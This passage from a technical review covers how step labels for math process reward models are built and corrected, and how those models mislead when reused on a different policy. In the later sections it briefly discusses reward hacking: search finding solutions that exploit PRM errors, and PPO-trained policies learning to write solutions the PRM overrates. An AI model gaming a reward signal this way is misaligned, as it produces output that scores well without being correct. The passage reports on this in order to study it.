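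SCAN's division fails when the completer repairs nearly every error. With a solve rate of 0.95 and a success rate of 0.90 after a wrong step, the wrong step's label is 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95. Like Zhao and colleagues' ratio, this label is roughly *c*, the chance that the completer fixes the error. SCAN therefore corrects for differences in ability between completers but not for differences in how often they repair errors.

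Dividing by the solve rate also can't fix the label of a correct step from which every rollout failed, because the result is still zero. At a solve rate of 0.1, one success in eight rollouts gives the maximum label of 1 and no successes give 0, so chance decides which label the step gets. SCAN therefore has to leave out problems with low solve rates.

Ding and colleagues first used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct to write and complete solutions to 7,500 MATH problems. A 7B PRM trained on the resulting 101,000 samples reached an F1 of 56.8 on *ProcessBench*. Adding 97,000 samples from a 7B Qwen model and a 3B Llama model raised the F1 to 59.1. The same base model trained on PRM800K's human labels scored 56.5. Generating all 197,000 samples took 374.5 GPU-hours.

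Ding and colleagues describe this as an improvement from 19.9 to 59.1, which overstates the effect of the correction, because 19.9 is the base model's score when prompted to criticise solutions, before any PRM training. Zhang and colleagues' PRM, trained from the same base model on plain rollout labels, scored 40.1, though on different data. Ding and colleagues also ran a closer comparison, in which they filtered rollout labels with a judge model, QwQ-32B, and trained on 100,000 samples. The PRM scored 52.5 without SCAN's corrections and 60.8 with them.

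Ding and colleagues added or changed one part of the method at a time, and their results support both parts of the labelling rule. Soft labels near the detected error improved *ProcessBench* and best-of-8 results, and dividing by the solve rate improved them further. A window of two steps worked better than using only hard labels or only soft labels. With the training set fixed at 30,000 samples, estimating the solve rate from 128 solutions worked better than from 64. Adding synthetic problems made the PRM considerably worse, and they suspect that many of these problems were unsolvable or had wrong reference answers.

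They also report that SCAN reduced the share of *ProcessBench* solutions with a misplaced first error from 56.2% to 19.1% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 51.8% to 29.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Division can't change which step is the first with no successes, so the improvement must come from leaving out unreliable solutions or from counting near misses more leniently. More errors remained with the Qwen model, which would be expected if many of them were repairs.

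SCAN treats every step as correct when a solution reaches the right answer, so it can't detect wrong steps in those solutions, as Ding and colleagues acknowledge. Zheng and colleagues found a wrong step in 18.8% of the right-answer solutions to MATH problems, though the share is probably lower on problems with high solve rates.

### Discounting the repairs

To detect repairs, Xie and colleagues have a judge model read each successful rollout together with the problem, the earlier steps and the step under test. A rollout that reached the answer by revising that step counts as a failure for the step. They then apply the usual "at least one success" rule to the corrected count.

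In the six-step example, two of the stronger completer's eight rollouts succeed after the wrong step 5, both by going back and fixing it. The judge must catch both to change the step's label from yes to no, because one remaining success is enough for a yes. A completer that often repairs errors therefore needs a very reliable judge. If six rollouts repair the error and the judge catches each repair 80% of the time, it catches all six only 26% of the time.

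The method can only lower labels, so it can't fix the label of a correct step from which the completer couldn't finish the solution. It may also miss a rollout that starts again from the problem without mentioning the faulty step. Some of its benefit may have little to do with repairs, because the prompt also asks the judge whether the step is mathematically valid, so the judge is partly labelling the steps itself.

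For the seven completers in Xie and colleagues' comparison, correcting the labels with a 7B judge brought their F1 to between 0.680 and 0.731 and narrowed the gap between the best and worst completers from 17.7 points to 5.1. A 14B judge was no better overall, and for the 32B completer, the labels it corrected had a lower F1 than those corrected by the 7B judge (0.634 against 0.680). No combination of completer and judge agreed with the human labels on more than 71% of steps.

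### Letting the PRM revise its own labels

To deal with the remaining errors, including correct steps labelled wrong, Xie and colleagues use the PRM itself:

1. Train a PRM on the labels corrected by the judge.
2. Have it score every step in the training data.
3. Where the score and the label differ by more than a threshold, replace the label with the score.
4. Train again on the revised labels, and repeat with a lower threshold.

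They ran three rounds, with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If a step has a label of 1 and the PRM scores it 0.4, its label becomes 0.4 in the first round.

The training data contained 128,000 solutions, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the completer and a general 7B Qwen model as the judge. On *ProcessBench*, a 7B PRM scored 30.4 with plain rollout labels, 44.3 after the judge's corrections and 57.4 after relabelling. A 1.5B PRM improved less, from 26.0 to 32.4 and then 39.0. The F1 calculated from the accuracies printed beside the 44.3 is about 47. If that is the correct score, the judge's corrections contributed more of the 7B model's 27-point gain and relabelling contributed less.

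One of their examples asks for the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101. The solution correctly divides by 3 and then by 7, which leaves 481, but it treats 481 as prime and answers 484. Since 481 is 13 × 37, the right answer is 3 + 37 = 40. A completer can easily correct this mistake, so rollouts tend to label the step correct. On a scale of 0 to 100, the PRM trained on plain rollout labels scored the faulty step 88.9. The score fell to 42.6 with the judge's corrections and to 35.8 with relabelling. The later steps, which build on the mistake, also scored much lower after the corrections.

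The other example is a step that correctly converts a number from base 3. The plain PRM scored it 40.3, and the PRM trained after the judge's corrections scored it 90.6. The judge can't have raised the step's own label, so the improvement must have come from how the PRM generalised, or from chance. Relabelling left the score almost unchanged, at 89.1.

Relabelling may reinforce a PRM's own mistakes, because it strengthens whichever label is more common among similar steps. Suppose a certain kind of sign error occurs in many solutions, and 20% of the affected steps are wrongly labelled yes. The PRM learns to score such steps at about 0.2. In the first round of relabelling, the wrong yeses fall to 0.2 and the noes stay at 0, so the average label drops from 0.2 to 0.04. But if the completer usually repairs this error and 80% of the steps are wrongly labelled yes, the PRM scores them at about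 0.8. The correct noes then rise to 0.8 and the yeses stay at 1, so the average label rises from 0.8 to 0.96. If every label for a certain kind of error is wrong, the PRM learns the wrong label and relabelling can't correct it.

Xie and colleagues rely on the judge having removed most errors before relabelling starts. Yet with the completer and judge they used here, the corrected labels matched human labels on only 69% of steps in their test. The increase in F1 suggests that the majority was right often enough for relabelling to help overall, but the PRM may still have become worse at detecting errors that the completer usually repairs.

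This problem, known as confirmation bias, also occurs in other kinds of machine learning. *Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) found that a well-known method for learning from noisy labels left many wrong labels uncorrected, so errors built up. *GRAM-R²* (2025) calls the spread of such errors a main challenge for reward models trained on their own labels.

Including some trusted labels reduces the risk. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) recommends a minimum number of them in every training batch. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) studies reinforcement learning in which a model trains partly on its own guesses at the answers, and finds that wrong guesses are the main cause of collapse. When only a limited number of true labels could be obtained, choosing them where they would change the training signal most worked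 best, while other ways of choosing still ended in collapse. For step labels, this suggests asking people to label the kinds of step on which the PRM and a judge disagree, rather than a purely random selection.

### Keeping only the labels that two methods agree on

Zhang and colleagues discard doubtful solutions instead of correcting them. In their comparison of label sources, the *ProcessBench* F1 was 40.1 for rollout labels, 46.5 for labels from a judge model and 56.5 for human labels. A good correction method should therefore close at least some of the 16-point gap between rollout and human labels.

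Their consensus filtering keeps a solution only if the rollouts and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, place the first error at the same step or if neither finds an error. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions from that comparison passed. A PRM trained on them did far better on *ProcessBench* than one trained on all the rollout labels. At this scale, it did only about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels, but with less than half the data.

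The larger experiment is more impressive. The filter kept 1.5 million of 3 million samples, and a 7B PRM trained on these scored 73.5. The judge, a larger model, scored only 61.2, so the PRM did more than copy it. It is less clear how much the rollouts contributed, because measuring that would require comparing this PRM with one trained on the judge's labels for all 3 million samples.

The filtered PRM was also better at finding errors in solutions that reach the right answer, where rollout labels are least useful. Averaged over the four parts of *ProcessBench*, it found the wrong step in 53.9% of these flawed solutions, compared with 38.2% for the PRM trained on human labels and 3.8% for one trained on the Math-Shepherd rollout labels. The filter helps because it removes solutions in which the judge found an error that the completer repaired, so fewer flawed solutions remain in the training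 data with every step labeled correct.

Agreement between rollouts and the judge is good evidence only if the two make different mistakes, and a higher pass rate can mean worse labels. Suppose rollouts locate the first error correctly in 50% of flawed solutions and the judge does so in 60%, independently. Both are right in 30% of cases and both are wrong in 20%. If they name the same wrong step in a fifth of the latter cases, the filter keeps 34% of the solutions, and 88% of those have the right label. If they name the same wrong step in half of them, the filter keeps 40% of the solutions, but only 75% of those have the right label.

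Shared mistakes are common among judge models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten open-weight judges choose the better of two answers and measured the correlation ρ between their errors. They estimate the number of independent judges that would carry the same information as n judges at

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.21, the ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three frontier models from different companies were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. By the same formula, two judges with that correlation are equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones, so a second strong judge adds little evidence to a filter.

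These results concern preferences between answers, not step labels. Rollouts and judges work so differently that they probably share fewer errors than two judges do, though Zhang and colleagues used Qwen models for both. The audit can show whether this holds for a particular dataset by counting how often the two methods pick the same wrong step. Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend using a small trusted sample to measure judges' accuracy and find their shared mistakes.

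Filtering also changes the mix of problems. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of solutions to school and Olympiad problems, with agreement on 70% of the school solutions and 20% of the Olympiad ones. After filtering, 78% of the solutions are to school problems. SCAN's rule on solve rates shifts the mix in the same direction. Flawed solutions may also become rarer, since agreeing on the position of an error is harder than agreeing that there is none.

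Losing flawed solutions could do more harm than losing data at random, which does little. Li and colleagues found that solutions with both correct and wrong steps were especially useful for training, but these made up only 7.67% of the image-based dataset they studied. A team that filters its labels can set quotas by difficulty and by whether solutions contain errors.

### What remains on hard problems

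The overall F1 hides a large difference in how these PRMs treat sound solutions. The middle columns below cover only the OlympiadBench part of *ProcessBench*. All six PRMs have 7 billion parameters, but they learned from different amounts of data:

| Training labels | Finds the first error | Accepts sound solutions | OlympiadBench F1 | Overall F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Zhang and colleagues) | 12.7% | 41.3% | 19.4 | 40.1 |
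| Judge model (Zhang and colleagues) | 24.7% | 97.1% | 39.4 | 46.5 |
| SCAN, 197,000 samples | 44.2% | 47.8% | 45.9 | 59.1 |
| Judge and relabelling (Xie and colleagues) | 35.8% | 60.5% | 44.1 | 57.4 |
| Consensus filtering, 1.5 million samples | 55.7% | 85.5% | 67.5 | 73.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 35.7% | 87.3% | 50.7 | 56.5 |

PRMs trained with SCAN or with Xie and colleagues' method match or beat those trained on human labels overall, but they reject sound Olympiad solutions far more often. The SCAN PRM rejects about half of them, compared with 13% for the PRM trained on human labels. This may be because some correct steps are still labelled as wrong, or because SCAN uses only problems the completer usually solves, so its PRM sees few sound solutions to hard problems. If a team used such a PRM to flag errors for human review, the false alarms would waste much of the reviewers' time.

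The PRM trained on judge labels, by contrast, accepts almost every sound solution but misses three quarters of the errors. Among the automatic methods, consensus filtering catches the most errors and is second only to the judge-label PRM in accepting sound solutions, though it also had the most training data and a 72B judge.

The type of error matters as well as difficulty. Ding and colleagues checked 60 errors by hand and found that their PRM handled 15 of 20 calculation errors correctly, but only 9 of 20 logical errors and 10 of 20 conceptual ones. The samples are small, but the differences are a reason to record the type of each error in the audit.

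After applying a correction, the team should repeat the audit on solutions it didn't use to choose the method. Setting aside half of the original 200 is enough to detect a large improvement. If the correction is a filter, the second audit should also include discarded solutions, to see how many correct labels the filter removed and which problems they came from.

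## Why labels from one completer mislead another policy

A step label that is accurate for the completer can be wrong for another model. Suppose a completer reaches the correct answer from a certain prefix 80% of the time, and a PRM correctly learns the label of 0.8. If the PRM then guides a weaker model that succeeds from that prefix only half the time, its score is 0.3 too high. This mismatch arises easily because teams reuse published PRMs and labelled datasets, replace the model they are guiding with a newer one, or train it further.

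Qiao and colleagues separate this error from the PRM's own mistakes. If s(h) is the PRM's score for the prefix h, then

s(h) − q(h, target policy) = [s(h) − q(h, completer)] + [q(h, completer) − q(h, target policy)].

The first bracket is the PRM's error in predicting the completer's success. The second is the *policy difference*, which doesn't depend on the PRM. If the PRM scores the prefix above at 0.85, its error for the weaker model is 0.35, of which 0.05 is the PRM's prediction error for the completer and 0.30 is the policy difference. More training data, more rollouts per prefix or a larger PRM can reduce the 0.05 but not the 0.30.

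The equation holds by definition, since it only subtracts the completer's success probability and adds it back. It is useful mainly for deciding what to measure. The total error isn't enough to identify the source of the error, because the two parts can cancel. For example, if a PRM wrongly scores the prefix at 0.5, that score is 0.3 too low for the completer but exactly right for the weaker model.

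The policy difference can also be positive or negative. Qiao and colleagues focus mainly on strong completers and weak target policies, where the difference is positive and the scores are too high. When the completer is weak and the target policy is strong, the difference is negative and the scores are too low.

### Unfamiliar solutions

A new target policy also writes different prefixes, with its own step lengths, usual methods and typical mistakes. A PRM trained on another model's solutions may score these prefixes inaccurately, even as predictions of the completer's success. This increases the PRM's own error but doesn't change the policy difference. The added error depends on which model wrote the training solutions, while the policy difference depends on which model completed them. In many datasets one model did both, so the two effects are hard to tell apart.

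Human labels involve no completer, so they help to separate the completer's effect from the effect of a mismatch in solutions. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, trained a PRM on PRM800K to guide a PaLM 2 model and found the data largely ineffective. Even best-of-N could exploit the PRM by finding solutions that scored well but were wrong. Snell, Lee and colleagues suspect the cause was a mismatch between PaLM 2's solutions and those in PRM800K, which GPT-4 wrote.

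Wang and colleagues had given a similar explanation for why a PRM trained on their rollout labels beat one trained on PRM800K at choosing among a LLaMA model's solutions to MATH problems. But their dataset was also four times as large as PRM800K. Neither team tested the explanation directly, for example by having people label the target policy's own solutions. Unfamiliar prefixes evidently don't always ruin a PRM, since in Zhang and colleagues' comparison of label sources, the one trained on PRM800K did about as well on a Qwen model's solutions as those trained on rollout labels.

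Snell and colleagues then switched to labels from the PaLM 2 model's own rollouts. The same model completed the solutions and used the scores, so the new labels introduced no mismatch between policies. But the switch replaced human judgments of each step with estimated success rates as well as making the prefixes familiar, so we can't tell from it how much the unfamiliar prefixes mattered.

A PRM can pick up biases from the solutions it was trained on. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compares two PRMs from the RLHFlow project, both built on Llama-3.1-8B. One was trained on a Mistral model's solutions, which averaged 237 tokens, and the other on a DeepSeek model's, which averaged 333. In a case study of beam search with Llama-3.1-8B, the PRM trained on shorter solutions gave high scores to short answers that were wrong. Search with the other PRM produced correct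 answers but used more tokens. The completers also differed, so solution length isn't the only possible reason.

### Wrong levels and wrong order

The harm from a difference between policies depends on how the scores are used. In the pencil problem from the start, completer B succeeded in 8 of 8 rollouts after the correct step and 6 of 8 after the wrong one, while completer A succeeded in 3 and 0. A team that guides A with B's labels will greatly overestimate A's chance of success after either step, but it will still pick the correct one.

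The order always stays the same if the target policy's success probability is an increasing function of the completer's. Park and colleagues point out that, for PRM scores in general, best-of-N and beam search only compare scores, so a transformation that preserves the scores' order doesn't change what they select. The function can differ from problem to problem, because both methods compare only solutions to the same problem.

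Setlur and colleagues use completers that keep the best of K continuations from one model. If that model is also the target policy, the completer ranks prefixes in the same order as the policy, because its success rate is 1 − (1 − q)^K, which rises with the policy's own success rate q. With K = 4, prefixes at 0.3 and 0.5 move up to 0.76 and 0.94. With K = 16, they move up to 0.997 and 0.99998. The order is still the same, but eight rollouts from each prefix will nearly always all succeed, so the two prefixes will usually get the same label and a PRM can't learn the difference between them.

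How step scores are combined also matters. If the target policy's success probabilities are an increasing function of the completer's, ranking solutions by their last or lowest score gives the same order for both models, but ranking them by their average score may not. Suppose the completer's success probabilities are 0.9 and 0.4 at the two steps of one solution, and 0.66 at both steps of another. The second solution has the higher average, 0.66 against 0.65. If the target policy's probabilities are the squares of these, the first solution has the higher average, 0.485 against 0.436.

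No increasing function connects two policies that find different things difficult. Take a counting problem with two partial solutions, both correct so far. The compact route leaves one hard piece of algebra, and the long route leaves twelve easy cases. A strong completer gets the algebra right 90% of the time and each easy case 97% of the time, so it finishes the long route with probability 0.97^12, or about 0.7. A weak target policy gets the algebra right only 20% of the time but each easy case 94.4% of the time, so it finishes the long route about half the time:

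| | Strong completer | Weak target policy | Score too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact route | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Long route | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

A PRM that predicts the completer's success probabilities perfectly will steer the target policy to the compact route, where that policy succeeds 20% of the time. Picking a route at random would give 35%, so using the completer's scores here is worse than using no scores. Subtracting the average excess of 0.45 from both scores leaves 0.45 and 0.25, still in the wrong order. Any recalibration that only shifts or stretches the scores also leaves their order unchanged.

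A completer's repairs can also reverse the ranking of two steps. Suppose it repairs a slip on an easy route 90% of the time and finishes a correct but difficult route 70% of the time. The wrong step then gets the higher score, even though a target policy that never rechecks earlier lines might succeed 0% of the time after the wrong step and 40% of the time after the correct one.

These reversals only affect unfinished solutions, since a final answer is right or wrong whichever policy is in use. They therefore have little effect on best-of-N if it ranks solutions by their last score, but they can affect every choice beam search makes between unfinished solutions.

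Scores at the wrong level cause errors when a system treats them as probabilities. Suppose a system samples just enough solutions for a 99% chance that at least one is correct. It needs log(1 − 0.99)/log(1 − q) solutions, rounded up, where q is the probability that each one is correct. If it uses the PRM's score of 0.9 as q, it samples two. But if the target policy's real success probability is 0.3, the system needs 13, and sampling two gives it only a 51% chance of a correct one.

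### Measurements of overestimation

Park and colleagues measured how far PRM scores were from the success rates of six target policies. Each policy wrote its own solutions and continued eight times from each prefix. The main PRM was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, trained on labels that passed Zhang and colleagues' consensus filter. The table gives each policy's single-attempt accuracy and the PRM's *Brier score*, the average squared difference between score and success rate. MATH500 is a set of 500 MATH problems, and the AIME problems come from 2024 and 2025. The two R1 models are Llama and Qwen models trained on outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

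| Target policy | Accuracy, MATH500 | Brier score, MATH500 | Accuracy, AIME | Brier score, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 0.241 | 0.4% | 0.194 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 0.205 | 2.7% | 0.227 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67.3% | 0.161 | 7.8% | 0.385 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 69.7% | 0.154 | 9.3% | 0.330 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 0.148 | 14.1% | 0.414 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 0.101 | 8.9% | 0.289 |

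Overestimation accounts for 71% to 92% of the squared error on MATH500 and at least 96% on AIME. Chance variation in the eight rollouts adds at most about 0.03 to a Brier score, so it can't explain these figures.

On MATH500 the error falls steadily as the target policy gets better, as expected if the policy difference is responsible. Park and colleagues report that overestimation is generally larger for weaker models, but the Brier scores on AIME mostly show the opposite, with the largest error for the most accurate policy. Almost no attempt succeeds on AIME, so the Brier score there mainly reflects how high the PRM's scores are. The PRM probably gives low scores to the 1B model's clumsy steps and high scores to the R1 models' more plausible ones. A different measure, which groups prefixes by score and weights each group equally, does show the largest errors on AIME for the two plain Llama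 models.

These measurements don't isolate the effect of changing the policy. Park and colleagues didn't measure any completer's success rate on the same prefixes, so the PRM's own error can't be separated from the policy difference. A more basic problem is that consensus filtering makes the labels close to judgments of correctness. By that standard, a correct first step on an AIME problem deserves a high score even if the model will almost certainly fail later. Part of the "overestimation" therefore comes from comparing a score for the step's correctness with the model's chance of solving the problem.

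An experiment in the same paper shows this. It used the 99% rule above to set the number of solutions for each problem, up to 64, from the PRM's score for the bare problem. On MATH500, this averaged about one solution per problem for all six policies, so the PRM must have scored nearly every problem at 0.99 or more. That makes sense for a PRM trained to detect errors, because a solution with no steps has no errors. But the PRM's score for the bare problem doesn't depend on which model will attempt it, so the 1B Llama model got the same number of solutions as a Qwen model that is more than three times as accurate. The Llama model was right 22.8% of the time, compared with 47.6% when the PRM chose among all 64 solutions.

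Park and colleagues also tested Shepherd-PRM, a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels. Its errors also lean towards overestimation, most visibly for weak models and on AIME. Rollout labels come closer to success probabilities, but Wang and colleagues trained their PRMs on hard labels, which can push scores far above the success probability even when the policy is the completer itself.

Qiao and colleagues come closer to isolating the policy difference. They trained an 8-billion-parameter PRM on a large set of image-based problems, with labels from rollouts by models in the InternVL2.5 series. They first tested it with the completer fixed. The PRM's errors centred on zero on held-out solutions from one part of the training data, but were considerably larger on geometry problems from a source left out of training. Since the same rollout policy produced the labels, these errors come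 from the PRM.

They then used InternVL2.5-2B as the target policy and had it complete each prefix 16 times. On held-out prefixes from UniGeo, a geometry dataset that is part of the training data, the PRM's scores were too high on average. Unfamiliar prefixes can't explain this, so it is the best evidence here for a policy difference. The evidence would be stronger with a matching measurement for the completer on UniGeo, because the errors that centred on zero came from another dataset. The bias was larger on MathVision, but there the problems were new and the 2B model had also written the prefixes, so the policy was not the only thing that changed.

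The policy difference can be measured without a PRM by having both models continue from the same prefixes and subtracting one success rate from the other. The dataset used by Qiao and colleagues already stores the completer's successes for each UniGeo prefix, so only the 2B model would need to generate rollouts. Running the same test on prefixes written by each model would also show whether the difference depends on which model wrote the prefix.

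Their other results suggest that not every overestimate comes from a policy difference. When the target policies are two newer 8B models, InternVL3-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B, overestimation still accounts for 93% and 89% of the ordinary PRM's average Brier score. If these models are at least as capable as the completer, the policy difference should on average be zero or negative, so the overestimation must come from the PRM's own error. Qiao and colleagues don't give the completer's size, so this remains uncertain.

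### A verifier that stopped helping

An early warning came from Wang and colleagues in 2023. They used their PRM's step scores as rewards to train a Mistral-7B model with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They also used reward models to choose among 256 solutions from the model before and after this training. These are the accuracies on MATH500:

| Way of choosing | Before training | After training |
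|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 35.1% | 42.3% |
| Outcome reward model | 36.4% | 41.3% |
| PRM | 37.3% | 41.1% |
| Vote weighted by PRM scores | 38.3% | 43.5% |

The PRM beat the majority vote by 2.2 points before the policy was trained and lost to it by 1.2 points afterwards. Wang and colleagues think the original reward model was no longer good enough for the improved policy. A difference between the completer and the policy would fit this result, because the labels still reflect what the old completer could finish, while the trained policy can finish more.

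However, the outcome reward model also fell behind, even though its labels involve no completer. Both reward models had learned from the same solutions by older models, so unfamiliar solutions probably hurt both. The PRM had a further disadvantage because the policy had trained to write solutions that the PRM scores highly. Errors that the PRM fails to penalise can survive such training, and the PRM is then of little use for detecting them. This would happen even if the completer and the target policy had started as the same model.

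The reversal is also small, about six problems out of 500. It didn't occur on GSM8K, where the PRM's lead over the majority vote shrank from 3.2 points to 1.0. The weighted vote still beat the plain one on MATH500 after training, so the scores were still of some use.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, tested the opposite mismatch, with labels from a weaker model than the target policy. A Mistral model and a DeepSeek model each wrote solutions and completed them 16 times from every step. The researchers then trained a PRM on each set of labels and used it both on the model that had produced the labels and on a stronger one. The table gives MATH500 accuracies for the PRMs trained on soft labels:

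| Completer | Target policy | One attempt | Best-of-4 | Best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-MetaMath-7B | The same model | 29.4% | 33.9% | 39.7% |
| Mistral-MetaMath-7B | DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | 51.0% | 51.4% | 55.4% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | The same model | 42.8% | 50.2% | 50.9% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B | 66.2% | 67.5% | 68.3% |

The PRMs also helped the stronger models, but less. Best-of-64 gained 10.3 points for the Mistral model and 4.4 for the stronger DeepSeek model. A stronger model has less room to improve, but that explains only part of the difference, because the PRM also removed a smaller share of the stronger model's errors (9%, compared with 15% for the Mistral model). For the other pair of models, the shares were 6% for the stronger model and 14% for the weaker one.

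The researchers' explanation is a negative policy difference, in which the PRM gives low scores to steps that the stronger model could finish from but the weak completer couldn't. This is plausible, but they didn't measure it, and unfamiliar prefixes would have a similar effect. They also saw little gain from larger N with OpenMath2 and called this reward hacking, meaning that the search finds solutions that exploit the PRM's mistakes. But the table also shows almost no gain between 4 and 64 of the DeepSeek completer's own solutions, so a change of policy isn't needed to explain the small gain with OpenMath2.

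The labels that *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* itself proposes also illustrate the distinction between level and order. For a success rate q, the label is

(1/η) · ln(1 + q(e^η − 1)),

where η controls how strongly it exaggerates small chances of success. At η = 2, a success rate of 0.5 becomes 0.72. The formula is an increasing function of q, so a perfect PRM would rank prefixes exactly as with soft labels. In practice the new labels gave slightly better results, 57.0% rather than 55.4% for the stronger DeepSeek model. A change in level can evidently affect how well a PRM learns. It can't correct an order that is wrong for the target policy.

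### When PRMs help other models

Even so, PRMs often help models that had no part in producing their labels. In Wang and colleagues' main results, a 7B model completed all the solutions, yet the resulting PRMs chose well among solutions from much larger models. For a 70B LLaMA model, accuracy on MATH500 was 44.5% with the PRM and 39.4% with a majority vote. The gain over the vote was 1.8 points for a 34B model and 1.6 points for a 67B model. On GSM8K, all three models gained at least 5 points.

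The conditions were favourable. The solutions were finished, so the PRM didn't have to predict how a different model would continue. The completer and the target policies had all trained on MetaMATH, which probably made their solutions similar. The PRMs were also large, with 34 or 70 billion parameters. When Wang and colleagues used a 7B reward model to choose among the 70B model's solutions, it did worse than a majority vote. All their PRMs learned from the same labels, so this failure has more to do with the PRM's capacity than with the completer.

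Accurate levels are neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful ranking. In Park and colleagues' tests, the Qwen PRM had its worst Brier score on MATH500 with the 1B Llama model, but choosing among 64 solutions raised that model's accuracy from 22.6% to 47.6%. The other five models gained between 5 and 18 points. Shepherd-PRM, built on labels from 2023, also helped all six, and raised R1-Qwen-7B from 75.6% to 84.8%. A third PRM, ReasonEval, had more accurate levels to begin with, but choosing by its scores lowered the same model's accuracy to 62.8%. (These comparisons are with a single attempt. A majority vote over the 64 solutions would be a harder test.)

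Liu and colleagues call a PRM *on-policy* if it was trained on the target policy's own solutions and *offline* otherwise, and they expect offline PRMs to be less accurate. On MATH500, with Llama-3.1-8B as the target policy, searches guided by the Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow PRMs did worse than majority voting, but searches guided by the Skywork and Qwen2.5-Math PRMs got much better as the budget grew.

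All of these PRMs were offline for Llama-3.1-8B, since their training solutions came from Mistral, DeepSeek, Llama-2 and Qwen models, so being offline can't explain why some helped and others didn't. Liu and colleagues found that search worked better with PRMs that were better at identifying wrong steps. The successful PRMs were also built on Qwen models specialised in mathematics. Liu and colleagues got a 1B model to outperform a 405B model on MATH500 by choosing the PRM and search method to suit the model and the task.

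Results also depended on how the PRM was used. Best-of-N usually beat step-by-step search with the Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow PRMs, while step-by-step search usually did better with the Skywork and Qwen PRMs. Liu and colleagues explain that a PRM that is unreliable on unfamiliar solutions does more harm when it selects every step, because the search can get stuck on a poor path. The difference between policies also suggests that step-by-step search is more vulnerable, since this difference affects only solutions that don't yet have an answer.

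Labels that track correctness have an advantage here because they depend less on the completer's particular abilities. In the example of the two routes, both partial solutions are correct, so a PRM that judges only correctness would score them about equally, and the weak model would succeed 35% of the time instead of 20%. That is still below the 50% it would reach on the better route, because correctness labels don't show what the target policy can finish. Setlur and colleagues found that a different completer can even help search if it distinguishes the target policy's good steps from its bad ones.

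The most recent tests, by Qiao and colleagues, show how small the benefit can be. Their ordinary PRM chose among 16 solutions from each of the two newer 8B models:

| Target policy | One attempt | Majority vote | Ordinary PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 51.8% | 54.3% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 49.4% | 52.2% | 52.2% |

These figures are averages over four image-based benchmarks. The PRM did worse than the majority vote for both models on MathVision and better for both on MathVista. It looks useful for either model when compared with a single attempt, but over a majority vote on the same 16 solutions it adds 0.6 points for InternVL3-8B and almost nothing for Qwen3-VL-8B. A team that reuses a PRM on a new model should therefore include a majority vote in its tests.

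## Adjusting step scores to a new policy

A team with an existing PRM and a new target policy has four main options, listed here from cheapest to most expensive:

| Option | New data from the target policy | Enough when |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the order of the scores | A small test set | The system only compares scores, and their order suits the target |
| Recalibrate the scores | A few thousand solutions with rollouts | The order is good, but the system treats scores as probabilities |
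| Relabel and retrain | Often 100,000 solutions or more | The order is wrong for the target |
| Estimate values by live rollouts | Rollouts for every solution during training | The target policy keeps changing |

All four require problems with known answers, because a rollout counts as a success only if its answer matches the known one. They also assume that the scores should predict the target's success. A team that only wants to find errors has no reason to adjust its PRM to the target's abilities.

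### What a wrong score costs

A team doesn't need to adjust its PRM's scores if the PRM beats a majority vote on the new policy's solutions and the team only compares the scores with each other.

The level matters when the system uses a score to decide how many solutions to sample. To have at least one correct solution with probability C, when each is correct with probability q, the system needs

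N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − q), rounded up.

With C = 0.95, a score of 0.6 leads to 4 samples. If the target's true success probability q is only 0.2, that score is too high and reduces accuracy, because 4 samples include a correct solution only 59% of the time and reaching 95% takes 14. A score of 0.2 when q is 0.6 wastes compute, because it leads to 14 samples when 4 would be enough.

### Recalibrating on fresh rollouts

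Park and colleagues adjust an existing PRM to one target policy at a time:

1. Take 500 questions from the MATH training set and have the target policy write 8 solutions to each.
2. Have the target policy write 8 rollouts from every prefix of those solutions, and record the success rate.
3. Replace the PRM's output layer with one that gives three numbers for each prefix: estimates of the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success rate. The new layer starts out giving the PRM's old score for all three.
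4. Train this layer, along with a small set of added weights inside the PRM, on the recorded success rates.

With ten steps per solution, this takes about 320,000 rollouts for 4,000 solutions. That is a lot for a calibration set, but 4,000 is only about 1% of the number of solutions in the Math-Shepherd data.

For a quantile level β, a prediction r and an observed success rate p, the loss is

β · max(0, p − r) + (1 − β) · max(0, r − p),

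averaged over the three levels. At β = 0.1, a prediction that is too high costs nine times as much as one that is equally far too low. If the observed rate is 0.5, predicting 0.7 costs 0.18 and predicting 0.3 costs 0.02. Among prefixes that look alike to the PRM, the loss is lowest when about a tenth of the observed rates fall below the prediction.

A PRM trained in the ordinary way would predict the average instead, which leads to too few samples. Suppose half of the problems that the PRM cannot distinguish have q = 0.2 and the other half have q = 0.8. The average is 0.5, which gives 5 samples at C = 0.95. Five samples almost always include a correct solution to the easier problems but include one only 67% of the time for the harder problems, so the overall rate is 84%. The 10% quantile is 0.2, which gives 14 samples, and the rate is then above 95% for both groups.

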